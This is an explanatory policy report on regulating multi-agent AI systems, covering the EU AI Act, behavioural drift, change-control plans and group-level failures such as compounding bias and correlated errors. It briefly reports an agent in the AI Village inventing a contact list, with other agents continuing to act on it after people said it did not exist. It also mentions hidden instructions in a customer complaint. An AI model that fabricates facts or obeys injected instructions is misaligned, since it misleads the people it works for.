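# Regulating Multi-Agent AI Systems Through Access, Decision Logic and Escalation

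## How multi-agent AI systems work and what model-level rules cover

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect one another's actions or information. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps. A trained model chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Firms already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and a few have begun to connect these agents to one another.

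AI-specific law has mostly regulated either trained models or finished products with a stated purpose. Connected agents fit neither category well, because their behaviour also depends on their tools, their stored information and one another. A supervisor (here always a public authority that oversees firms) has to know how these parts interact before it can judge where to intervene.

### From one model to several agents

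An online retailer that wants software to deal with its customers might start with a large language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The model can write a courteous reply to a complaint about a broken lamp. On its own, it cannot look up the order, send money or keep information from one conversation for the next.

A loop turns the model into an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing the result, repeated until the task is done. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop, so the report does not count it as an agent. Engineers call the program that runs the loop a harness. Suppose the model outputs a request for the details of the lamp order. The harness sends the request to the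 order database and returns the answer to the model as new text. The model then produces the next step, perhaps a message asking for a photograph of the damage. The harness can also hold an action back until a person approves it.

The order database is one of the agent's tools, which determine what actions it can take. If the retailer connects the same model to its payment service, the words "refund £60" become a transfer of £60. Most agents also have a memory, which is information they store and use in later tasks. The retailer's agent might store a note that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early. Such notes are useful, but they mean the agent may treat the same complaint differently in June than it did in March, even though the model hasn't changed.

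Now the retailer splits the work among three agents. One handles enquiries, one issues refunds and one checks and reserves stock. A fourth program, the orchestrator, divides each customer's request among them and combines the results. When the complaint about the lamp arrives, the orchestrator has the enquiries agent confirm the purchase and the stock agent look for a replacement. No replacement is available until next month, so the orchestrator passes the case to the refunds agent, which refunds the customer. Handing over a task with some of the authority to carry it out is called delegation. All three agents may run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and memories.

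The agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel as a link, including a file that two agents both read and write. If the stock agent wrongly marks the lamp as discontinued in a shared record, the refunds agent may refund orders that the retailer could have replaced.

This retailer is somewhat ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing systems tended to be simpler than the one described here, with a router passing the whole conversation to a specialist agent and often only one agent active at a time. These findings come from a selection of firms in a fast-moving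 market. Reid and colleagues also found that consumers' own agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. Retailers don't control this trend, and it means the complaint about the lamp may come from a software agent.

### What the EU AI Act regulates

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that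 runs on another firm's model involves both, and the provider of each has its own duties.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's two existing definitions cover them, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the retailer bought its customer-service system from a software firm that built it on a large AI developer's model, the AI developer would be the provider of the model, the software firm the provider of the system, and the retailer the deployer. If the retailer had built the system itself, it would be both provider and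 deployer of the system, but the AI developer would still have the duties attached to the model.

System-level duties depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels: banned practices, high-risk uses such as sorting CVs or scoring credit, limited-risk uses, and everything else. Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must put them through a conformity assessment before sale, keep the automatic logs they control, register the systems and correct faults, according to the copy of the Act in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use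 and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of this will normally apply to the retailer. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents, including those that process refunds, under data protection law and Article 50, the Act's transparency article. Article 50 requires the provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. A customer-service agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The Act therefore requires far more of a system that ranks job applicants than of one that routinely pays out money. That difference is defensible if the aim is to protect fundamental rights, but less so if the concern is what software can do unattended.

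Guidance on the Act has begun to address linked systems. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat several AI systems, including agentic ones, as a single system if they have a combined purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product into parts. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the disclosure rules in Article 50 do not cover communication between machines unless it is part of a chain that ends with a person. The stock agent's messages to the refunds agent are part of such a chain because it ends with a customer.

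The EU AI Act's dates changed in 2026. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attribute the burden on firms to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. The schedule below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the date for older models, which comes from separate Commission guidance.

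| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 disclosure duties; enforcement of the duties on models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

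As of December 2026, the rules on models are in force and enforceable, while the main rules on systems are at least a year away. The amending regulation names agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The list puts it in a residual category for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### What model-level transparency asks for

Model-level transparency rules require providers to document or disclose a model's training, abilities, tests and risks. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, adopt a copyright policy, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.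 *Annex XII* specifies that this information includes the model's intended tasks and how it can interact with outside software. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Under the Act, "systemic risk" means dangers that are specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. When designating a model, the Commission can consider its autonomy and use of tools. Providers of these models must assess, mitigate and document the risks.

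The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns these duties into concrete measures. It covers a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, and it calls for monitoring after release, so model-level rules do address agents at least partly. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing gives weaker protection than following an official EU standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested such a standard for models by October 2026.

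Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require mitigations. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn.

California took a similar approach in 2025 with SB 53, a law on large AI developers. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) group it with the EU Act as an effort focused on how the leading developers build and release models. They also cite its whistleblower protections, which do not depend on what a given model can do.

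### The case for regulating the model

Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it. A supervisor can know all of them, hold regular technical meetings with each and build up expertise on a handful of products. The AI Office has worked this way since 2025. Nobody could do the same for every shop, clinic and software firm that builds agents on those models. Goemans and colleagues, who want rules beyond the model, concede that even identifying the system providers that matter would be challenging.

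Another reason to regulate the model is that dangers are easier to address before release. If testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer can train the ability away, add safeguards or tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. After release, thousands of products may depend on the model, and if the weights are public, no one can recall them. The developer is also better equipped to test for dangerous abilities. A retailer that uses a model to process lamp refunds has no laboratory for testing whether it can provide dangerous information about pathogens, and requiring one would be unreasonable.

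Then there is reach. Suppose the retailer's model tends to follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a complaint. The retailer could patch its three agents one at a time, and so could every other business with the same problem. If the developer corrects the model it hosts, every product that uses the updated version benefits. Heavy reliance on a few models strengthens this point, because it spreads a single flaw everywhere and leaves a single place to repair it. (Copies of an open model that firms have already downloaded are the awkward exception.)

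The software around a model cannot fully make up for a weak model. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection to their own thesis, noting that many of the most impressive agent systems ran on models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model is still the main point of leverage for regulators. The argument seems close to decisive for catastrophic misuse, and any sensible scheme would keep strong duties on the few firms that train the most capable models.

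### Non-model gains

Those duties do not cover capabilities gained later. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that come from neither a model's initial training nor the standard refinement that follows it, and they distinguish three kinds.

Inference gain comes from spending more computing power while the model works on a problem. With one such technique, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Results like these make any rule that sorts models by the size of their training run less effective.

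Systems gain comes from the tools, elaborate instructions and teams of agents that engineers build around the model. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Designs like these are cheap compared with training a model, and they spread freely once someone publishes them.

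Asset gain requires assets the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Its size is hard to estimate because the people who hold these assets do not publish their results.

All three cause the same problem for a supervisor who relies on tests before release. The developer tests the model with the combinations of software and computing budget it can think of, and someone else later finds a better one. Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure. To the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, they reply that as cheap additions improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the best achievable level stays the same. This reply is convincing for misuse, but it leaves open how large the gains are in general, and they themselves call for better ways to measure them. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google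 DeepMind, which might welcome sharing duties more widely, although they say plainly that they want to keep rules on models and add to them.

The retailer example shows a plainer gap, which does not depend on any gain in ability. Suppose the retailer raises the refunds agent's limit from £50 to £500, lets that agent act on the stock agent's notes, and stops requiring an employee to approve large payments. The model is unchanged, but the system can now lose ten times as much on each mistake, and an error in the stock records can trigger payments. Even complete model documentation would not show these changes, because Article 53 requires the AI developer to give information to the firms that build on its model and requires nothing about the retailer's settings in return. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" covers changes to a system after approval, but it belongs to the high-risk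 rules and so does not help here. Consumer, contract and data protection law still bind the retailer, and people disagree about whether that is enough.

Each of those changes involved a setting that someone chose and that a supervisor could require, limit, inspect or forbid. Supervision works through such settings, which cover what each agent can access, the rules its decisions must follow, when a person must decide, the terms on which agents with different owners deal with each other, and the records that show what happened and who is responsible for the harm.

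## When a system changes after it has been approved

If the retailer raises the refunds agent's limit from £50 to £500, a supervisor can ask whoever made the decision to explain it. Agents can also change without anyone at the firm deciding to change them. The supplier may switch to a newer model, or the agent's memory may fill with notes from complaints it has handled, which no assessor has read. Approval before sale works best when the product in use is still the one the assessor examined, which will often not be true of agents a year later.

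### Four kinds of change

The refunds agent's memory grows during ordinary work because the agent stores notes on its cases. In later cases, the harness adds the relevant notes to the model's input, so the model may decide differently even though it has not changed.

Retraining alters the model itself. The supplier might collect a year of refund decisions, including the ones employees reversed, and train the model further on them. This produces a new set of weights with a release date, and the supplier can keep the old set for comparison.

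Sometimes the supplier replaces the model altogether. If the AI developer retires the model behind the refunds agent, the software firm has to connect the agent to a newer one. The new model may be better on average but worse at handling some type of complaint that matters to the retailer.

A new tool can greatly change what an agent can do, even if the model and memory stay the same. If the retailer connects the refunds agent to its customer accounts, the agent may now be able to close accounts, when before it could only send money.

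Retraining or replacing a model, adding a tool, and changes in an agent's memory can all cause behavioural drift, which is a change over time in what a deployed system does. A supplier at least knows when it retrained or replaced a model or added a tool. But memory changes a little with every case, and separately in every copy of the agent.

### Two copies with one version number

Suppose the retailer runs two copies of the refunds agent, one for customers in the north and one for customers in the south. On 1 March both have the same model version, instructions and tools, and empty memories. That spring, a courier in the north keeps marking parcels as delivered before they arrive, and the northern copy stores a note that reports of missing parcels are usually genuine. In the south, fraudsters open new accounts and claim refunds for parcels they have received, and the southern copy stores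 a note that reports of missing parcels from new customers are often false.

In June, a new customer in each region reports that a £60 lamp never arrived. The northern copy pays the refund at once, while the southern copy holds it and asks for evidence. Neither copy has malfunctioned, and each note was a reasonable response to local events. But a supervisor who asks which version the retailer is running will get the same number for both copies, because the number identifies only the model, not the notes. In March, an assessor would have examined the model together with its instructions, tools, settings and an empty memory. By June neither copy fits that description, because both have notes in memory.

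Random variation makes drift harder to find. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same agent with the same memory may pay a claim on one run and query it on the next. The retailer has to run the same kind of test claim many times. If the northern copy pays 90 claims out of 100 in March and 40 in June, something has changed. If it pays 87 in June, chance could easily explain the difference, since the count typically varies by about three either way at this sample size. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 87%, the retailer would need nearly 1,800 test claims on each occasion. That is practical for a short refund decision, but much less so for a task that takes an hour and involves several outside systems.

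### The EU test for a substantial modification

EU law deals with later changes through the concept of substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems. The refunds agent normally falls outside it. Suppose the retailer also buys an agent that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops, which is a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through a similar case.

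Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on sale or in use is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

On this wording, a change that the provider foresaw and assessed is not a substantial modification, even if its effects are large. If a change meets both conditions, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. A retailer that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system. Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding manual on product law, firms are not expected to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

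Article 43(4) also exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" (European Commission, *Recital 128*). That phrase seems broad enough to include an agent that adapts through its notes, although the recital doesn't mention memory.

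The recital also sets a lower threshold for reassessment than the article. It applies whenever a change "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires that the change has affected it. A provider that cannot tell what an update has done would have to reassess under the recital, but not clearly under the article. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not override its articles, so whether that provider must reassess remains unsettled. The European Union left both articles unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

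### Applying the test

Article 43(4) fits retraining best. In one of Schnurr's variants, a personnel department regularly retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the provider planned for this and set limits on the shift, the retraining does not count as a substantial modification while performance stays within those limits. If nobody planned for it, the retraining would count as one if the shift affects the accuracy or bias requirements. The rules on general-purpose models are unlikely to apply to such retraining. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

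A replacement model fits the exemption less well, because the system has not learned anything. The supplier would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). It can plan to replace the model at some point and specify the tests that any successor must pass, but it cannot assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A replacement that significantly alters the accuracy of the rankings would therefore probably need reassessment, unless the original assessment set out how the supplier would check it.

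Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent that picks from a documented list of tools is working as designed, provided that the provider tested and assessed this behaviour. The same does not hold for a tool from outside the list. Schnurr gives the example of a hiring system that gains the ability to analyse applicants' videos and begins to assess existing employees for promotion. Both changes probably count as substantial if the first assessment did not cover them, because the video feature brings new risks and promotion is a separate high-risk use. Extending the original system from entry-level jobs to every job at the company is harder to classify, as is lowering the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the supplier provides.

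Changes caused by memory are the hardest to classify. Nannini and colleagues treat adaptation within a single session as normal operation if the provider anticipated it. They classify memory that persists across sessions and gradually changes what the agent does as emergent drift, which may mean the system's assessment no longer covers it. Both descriptions could fit the hiring agent. Its provider foresaw that it would store notes, but not that after 400 interviews the notes would lead it to favour applicants who live near the shop.

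One difficulty is that EU product law treats a change as a discrete event. Under the Blue Guide, a software update is substantial if it alters the product's original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent can change a great deal without a new release, and call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The AI Act's own definition of substantial modification helps because it doesn't require a new release, but someone must still identify a change and compare the system before and after it.

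To partly address changes that are too small to count individually, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr would exempt routine updates and worries that a strict reading would discourage firms from improving their systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, would benefit from that exemption. The worry is still reasonable, because a supplier that faces a full reassessment for every repair has a reason to delay repairs.

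Many agents have no earlier assessment to compare with, because a general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk never goes through a conformity assessment. Schnurr describes personnel staff who begin to use such an assistant to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to deploy it for recruitment. If the supplier then adds planning and tools, the assistant may take up high-risk work as part of a broader task. The test for substantial modification cannot be used to establish when the change happened, because nobody recorded a starting point.

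### Whether drifting agents can comply

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently go on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. The provider has to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and logging, and has to monitor the system after sale. To do this, they argue, it must be able to show that the agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment, which is impossible if it cannot detect or describe the drift. They attribute the problem to engineering, because a provider cannot separate drift from random variation unless it records the agent's tools, memory and rules as carefully as it records versions of its code.

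The paper, published in April 2026, prematurely described the requirements as "already binding". The rules for listed high-risk uses were not due to apply until that August, and in July the European Union postponed them to December 2027. They therefore do not yet keep a hiring agent whose behaviour has drifted off the market.

The high-risk rules may not cover some agents even after they start to apply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A memory that fills up as the designers intended is hard to call a design change, so a hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could drift for years without coming under the high-risk rules. If the supplier rebuilt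 the agent to make its drift traceable, that might bring it under them.

The argument is stronger as a prediction about agents that go on sale once the rules apply, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues describe how a provider could avoid the problem. The provider could take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and write down a procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. An agent with these controls would not drift untraceably, so the argument rules out only agents whose makers keep poor records.

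However, a snapshot shows only what the notes were on a given day, not how they would affect the agent's behaviour. The provider needs good behavioural tests to find that out, but the same paper acknowledges that no mature ones exist for drift in multi-agent systems. It cites a study by Rath that measured drift in such systems and found that performance declined unevenly, in ways that current monitoring is not designed to detect. If this is common, even careful providers would struggle to detect drift.

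Another way to comply depends less on tracing. The Act requires appropriate accuracy and effective oversight, but it does not explicitly require an explanation for every shift in behaviour. If the hiring agent can only propose a ranking, a person reviews each application, and the provider checks the results for every group of applicants each month, the provider might keep the risks within the assessed range without knowing which note caused which ranking. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept this approach, which would work less well for an agent that acts alone.

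### How banks check their models

US banks have followed general guidance on checking their models since 2011. Three bank regulators jointly issued the current version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In the guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

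Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. Reviewers check whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose, and they need enough independence and standing in the bank to force changes. They also compare the model's estimates with actual outcomes. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it and may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it if performance falls outside set thresholds.

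Suppose a bank's model predicts that 3% of a group of loans will default within a year, and 5% do. If the model hasn't changed since, the bank can conclude that it underestimates the risk. If an agent with a growing memory had assessed the loans instead, the defaults would be evidence about the agent as it was a year ago. By now the agent would have another year of notes in its memory, and it might make different errors on new loans.

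The guidance advises banks to monitor how a model performs as products, clients and markets change and, when planning validation, to consider how often the model itself changes. But the sources of change it lists for monitoring are all outside the model, and changes inside the model come from people recalibrating or rebuilding it. The method can handle a model that changes on known dates, but it is much less useful for one that changes with every case.

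The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance. The Federal Reserve's text excludes these models in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, gives the same reason. The regulators do not argue that validation would fail on an agent, so the exclusion is not evidence that it would.

 

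The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, though regulators can act against unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC also withdrew the 2011 guidance, which did not exclude these systems because it predated them. It announced that it plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

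### Approving a range of changes in advance

A supervisor can approve a range of changes in advance, setting tests that each change must pass and limits it must stay within. Requiring a new approval after every change would delay security repairs and would be impossible for changes to the system's memory.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this through predetermined change control plans. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance for AI devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new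 application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

A hospital example from Schnurr shows how such a plan might work, although it is set in the EU. A program estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications after surgery. Its provider recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. An FDA-style plan for this update could name the source of the new records, the accuracy required for each age group and the conditions for withdrawing the update. The provider would test the new version and release it only if it passed.

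In the same example, another program on the ward uses the risk score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. After the update, a given score corresponds to a somewhat different patient, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm program. To cover this, the plan would need to require tests of the connected programs too, or at least a warning to their providers.

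For agents, a plan can cover some changes much better than others:

| Change | What a plan can fix in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Type of data, required accuracy, largest permitted shift for any group | Effects on cases outside the tests |
| New model | Tests before release, return to the old model after a failure | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |
| New tool | A list of permitted tools and what the agent may do with each | Unexpected combinations of tools |
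| Growing memory | What the agent may store, for how long, and when to test or reset it | What the notes will contain and how the agent will act on them |

Data protection law already supports some limits on memory. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority called for agents' memories to be separated by user and purpose, with strict retention periods and a way to erase them. These limits concern personal data, and the northern refunds agent's note about a courier company probably contains none, yet it changes who gets paid. A change plan could cover that note by requiring the retailer to test each copy with its current memory every month and to restore an earlier snapshot if the share of refunds moves outside an agreed range.

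The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but under the AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring systems, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Schnurr notes that these providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment's scope, which affects how often they or their customers will need a new assessment. A provider could therefore describe future changes so loosely that almost nothing would fall outside the plan. A supervisor can guard against this by requiring the provider to specify each change in the plan, along with a test that the change could fail.

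The refunds agent has no approval that a supervisor could attach a plan to, so the supervisor would first have to require a baseline, consisting of a dated record of the model, instructions, tools, settings and memory, and the results of a standard set of test claims. Without a baseline, the retailer can show how its two agents have changed since March only if someone happened to keep a copy of the earlier versions.

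## When agents pass their own checks but the group fails

A firm can keep a dated baseline for every agent it runs, test each agent against its baseline, and still not know what the agents do together, even if it owns them all and can change any of them. A bad outcome need not come from a faulty agent. Small shortfalls can add up, an error can pass from one agent to the next, copies of one model can make the same mistake, and every agent can do its own part while none checks the combined result. Agents with different owners may also compete or collude, which calls for other rules.

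### Two stages that pass and a whole that fails

Suppose the retailer's hiring system now has two agents. The first reads applications and passes some to the second, which assesses those applicants and approves some for a job. The retailer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent passes | 60% (600 of 1,000) | 51% (510 of 1,000) | 85% |
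| Second agent approves, of those left | 50% (300 of 600) | 42.5% (about 217 of 510) | 85% |
| Whole system approves | 30% | 21.7% | 72% |

The retailer checks each agent against a four-fifths test, under which the less successful group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Both agents pass at 85%, but the system as a whole fails at 72% because the second agent's shortfall applies to a group that the first has already reduced (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225).

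The yardstick is used here only for arithmetic, and any limit between 73% and 85% would illustrate the same point. It comes from US guidelines on employee selection that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026.

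Both agents treated group B worse, so it is fair to say that both were at fault and the check was too lax. The retailer could tighten it. For the whole line to reach 80%, each of two equal stages would need a ratio of at least 89.4%, and each of five would need at least 95.6%. Nobody could set the limit for one agent without knowing how many others are in the line, so counting approvals at the end is simpler.

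*Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, the disparities at each stage of a two-stage hiring process multiply. It also includes a scenario in which the hiring stage cancels out a correction made at the interview stage.

In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) take fairness to mean that similar people receive similar treatment, and show that two stages that are each fair can together produce any degree of unfairness. This can happen because a later stage may compare each person with whoever is left after the earlier one. For example, a company might hire equally able people from groups A and B but always put those from group B in teams that already have a star. If it then promotes the best performer in each team, the new hires from group B never get promoted, even though the hiring is even-handed and each promotion goes to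 the best person. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the design of one stage has to depend in some way on the design of the others.

### A simulated lender

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulated lender whose components all pass their own checks while the lender turns away far more of one group. The three researchers work at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, and published the paper in September.

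In the simulation, 200 components decide on loan applicants from two groups that are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are more uncertain (an uncertainty of 0.65 on the paper's scale, against 0.30 for the other group). Each component lowers an applicant's score by this uncertainty multiplied by a caution setting. At a setting of 0.3, an applicant with a full file loses 0.09 and one with a thin file loses almost 0.20. At a setting of 1, they lose 0.30 and 0.65. All the components adjust their caution in response to the same signal about losses on the loan book.

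The local check tests only whether two applicants with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so the check found no violations even as the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers then added a monitor that measured the gap across all the components. When the gap exceeded 5 points, a limit chosen for the simulation, not a legal one, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

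All of this evidence is simulated. The components are fixed formulas rather than language models, the applicants are synthetic, and there is no data from Santander or any other firm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state that the size of the effects will not carry over to real lending. They also gave the monitor direct access to the gap, whereas a real lender would face delays and unreliable information about group membership.

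The simulation also shows less about interaction than the paper's title suggests. Comparing a single component's approval rates for the two groups would also have revealed a gap, so the local check failed mainly because it measured the wrong thing. Combining the components adds the shared signal, which makes all 200 more cautious together, so none offsets the others.

A second simulation in the paper compared two monitors for early warning of violations. One counted prohibited actions, and the other compared the whole mix of decisions with the expected mix. The second monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, against 12 for the first. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that the mix of permitted actions changed first, which favours the second monitor.

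Experiments with real language models give a more mixed picture. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of them at the payments company Visa, had groups of three different models discuss cases from public data on incomes and loans, then compared the groups' accuracy for men and women. On the income data, the models in one group had individual accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points, but the gap rose to over 13 after discussion. In another group, individual gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points fell to 9.2 or 7.7, depending on how the discussion was organised.

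Across 20 such groups, bias typically fell modestly on most measures, but in rare cases it rose up to tenfold. The income test used only 488 people, so a two-point difference reflects only a handful of cases, and a tenfold increase is easier to reach when the starting gap is very small. The results still give a supervisor good reason not to infer a group's bias from its members' scores, because the group can be more or less biased than those scores suggest.

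### Errors that spread and errors in common

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot forwards a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney to a booking agent. The request is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Each agent acted reasonably, but the booking failed because the request omitted those details.

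Other chains do start with a plain mistake, which later agents treat as fact. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another to look it up. The second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The group spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Replacing o3 would have removed the original error, but the other agents would still have been prone to treat a file's name as evidence of its contents.

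Later agents often fail to correct earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Adding agents to vote on an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent agents are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, but their agreement will make the answer look more reliable.

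Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps less than it seems to, and better models may not solve the problem.

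Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions. They then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. A retailer whose shops each ran their own screening agent could similarly reject the same people at every shop.

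### When each agent leaves the checking to others

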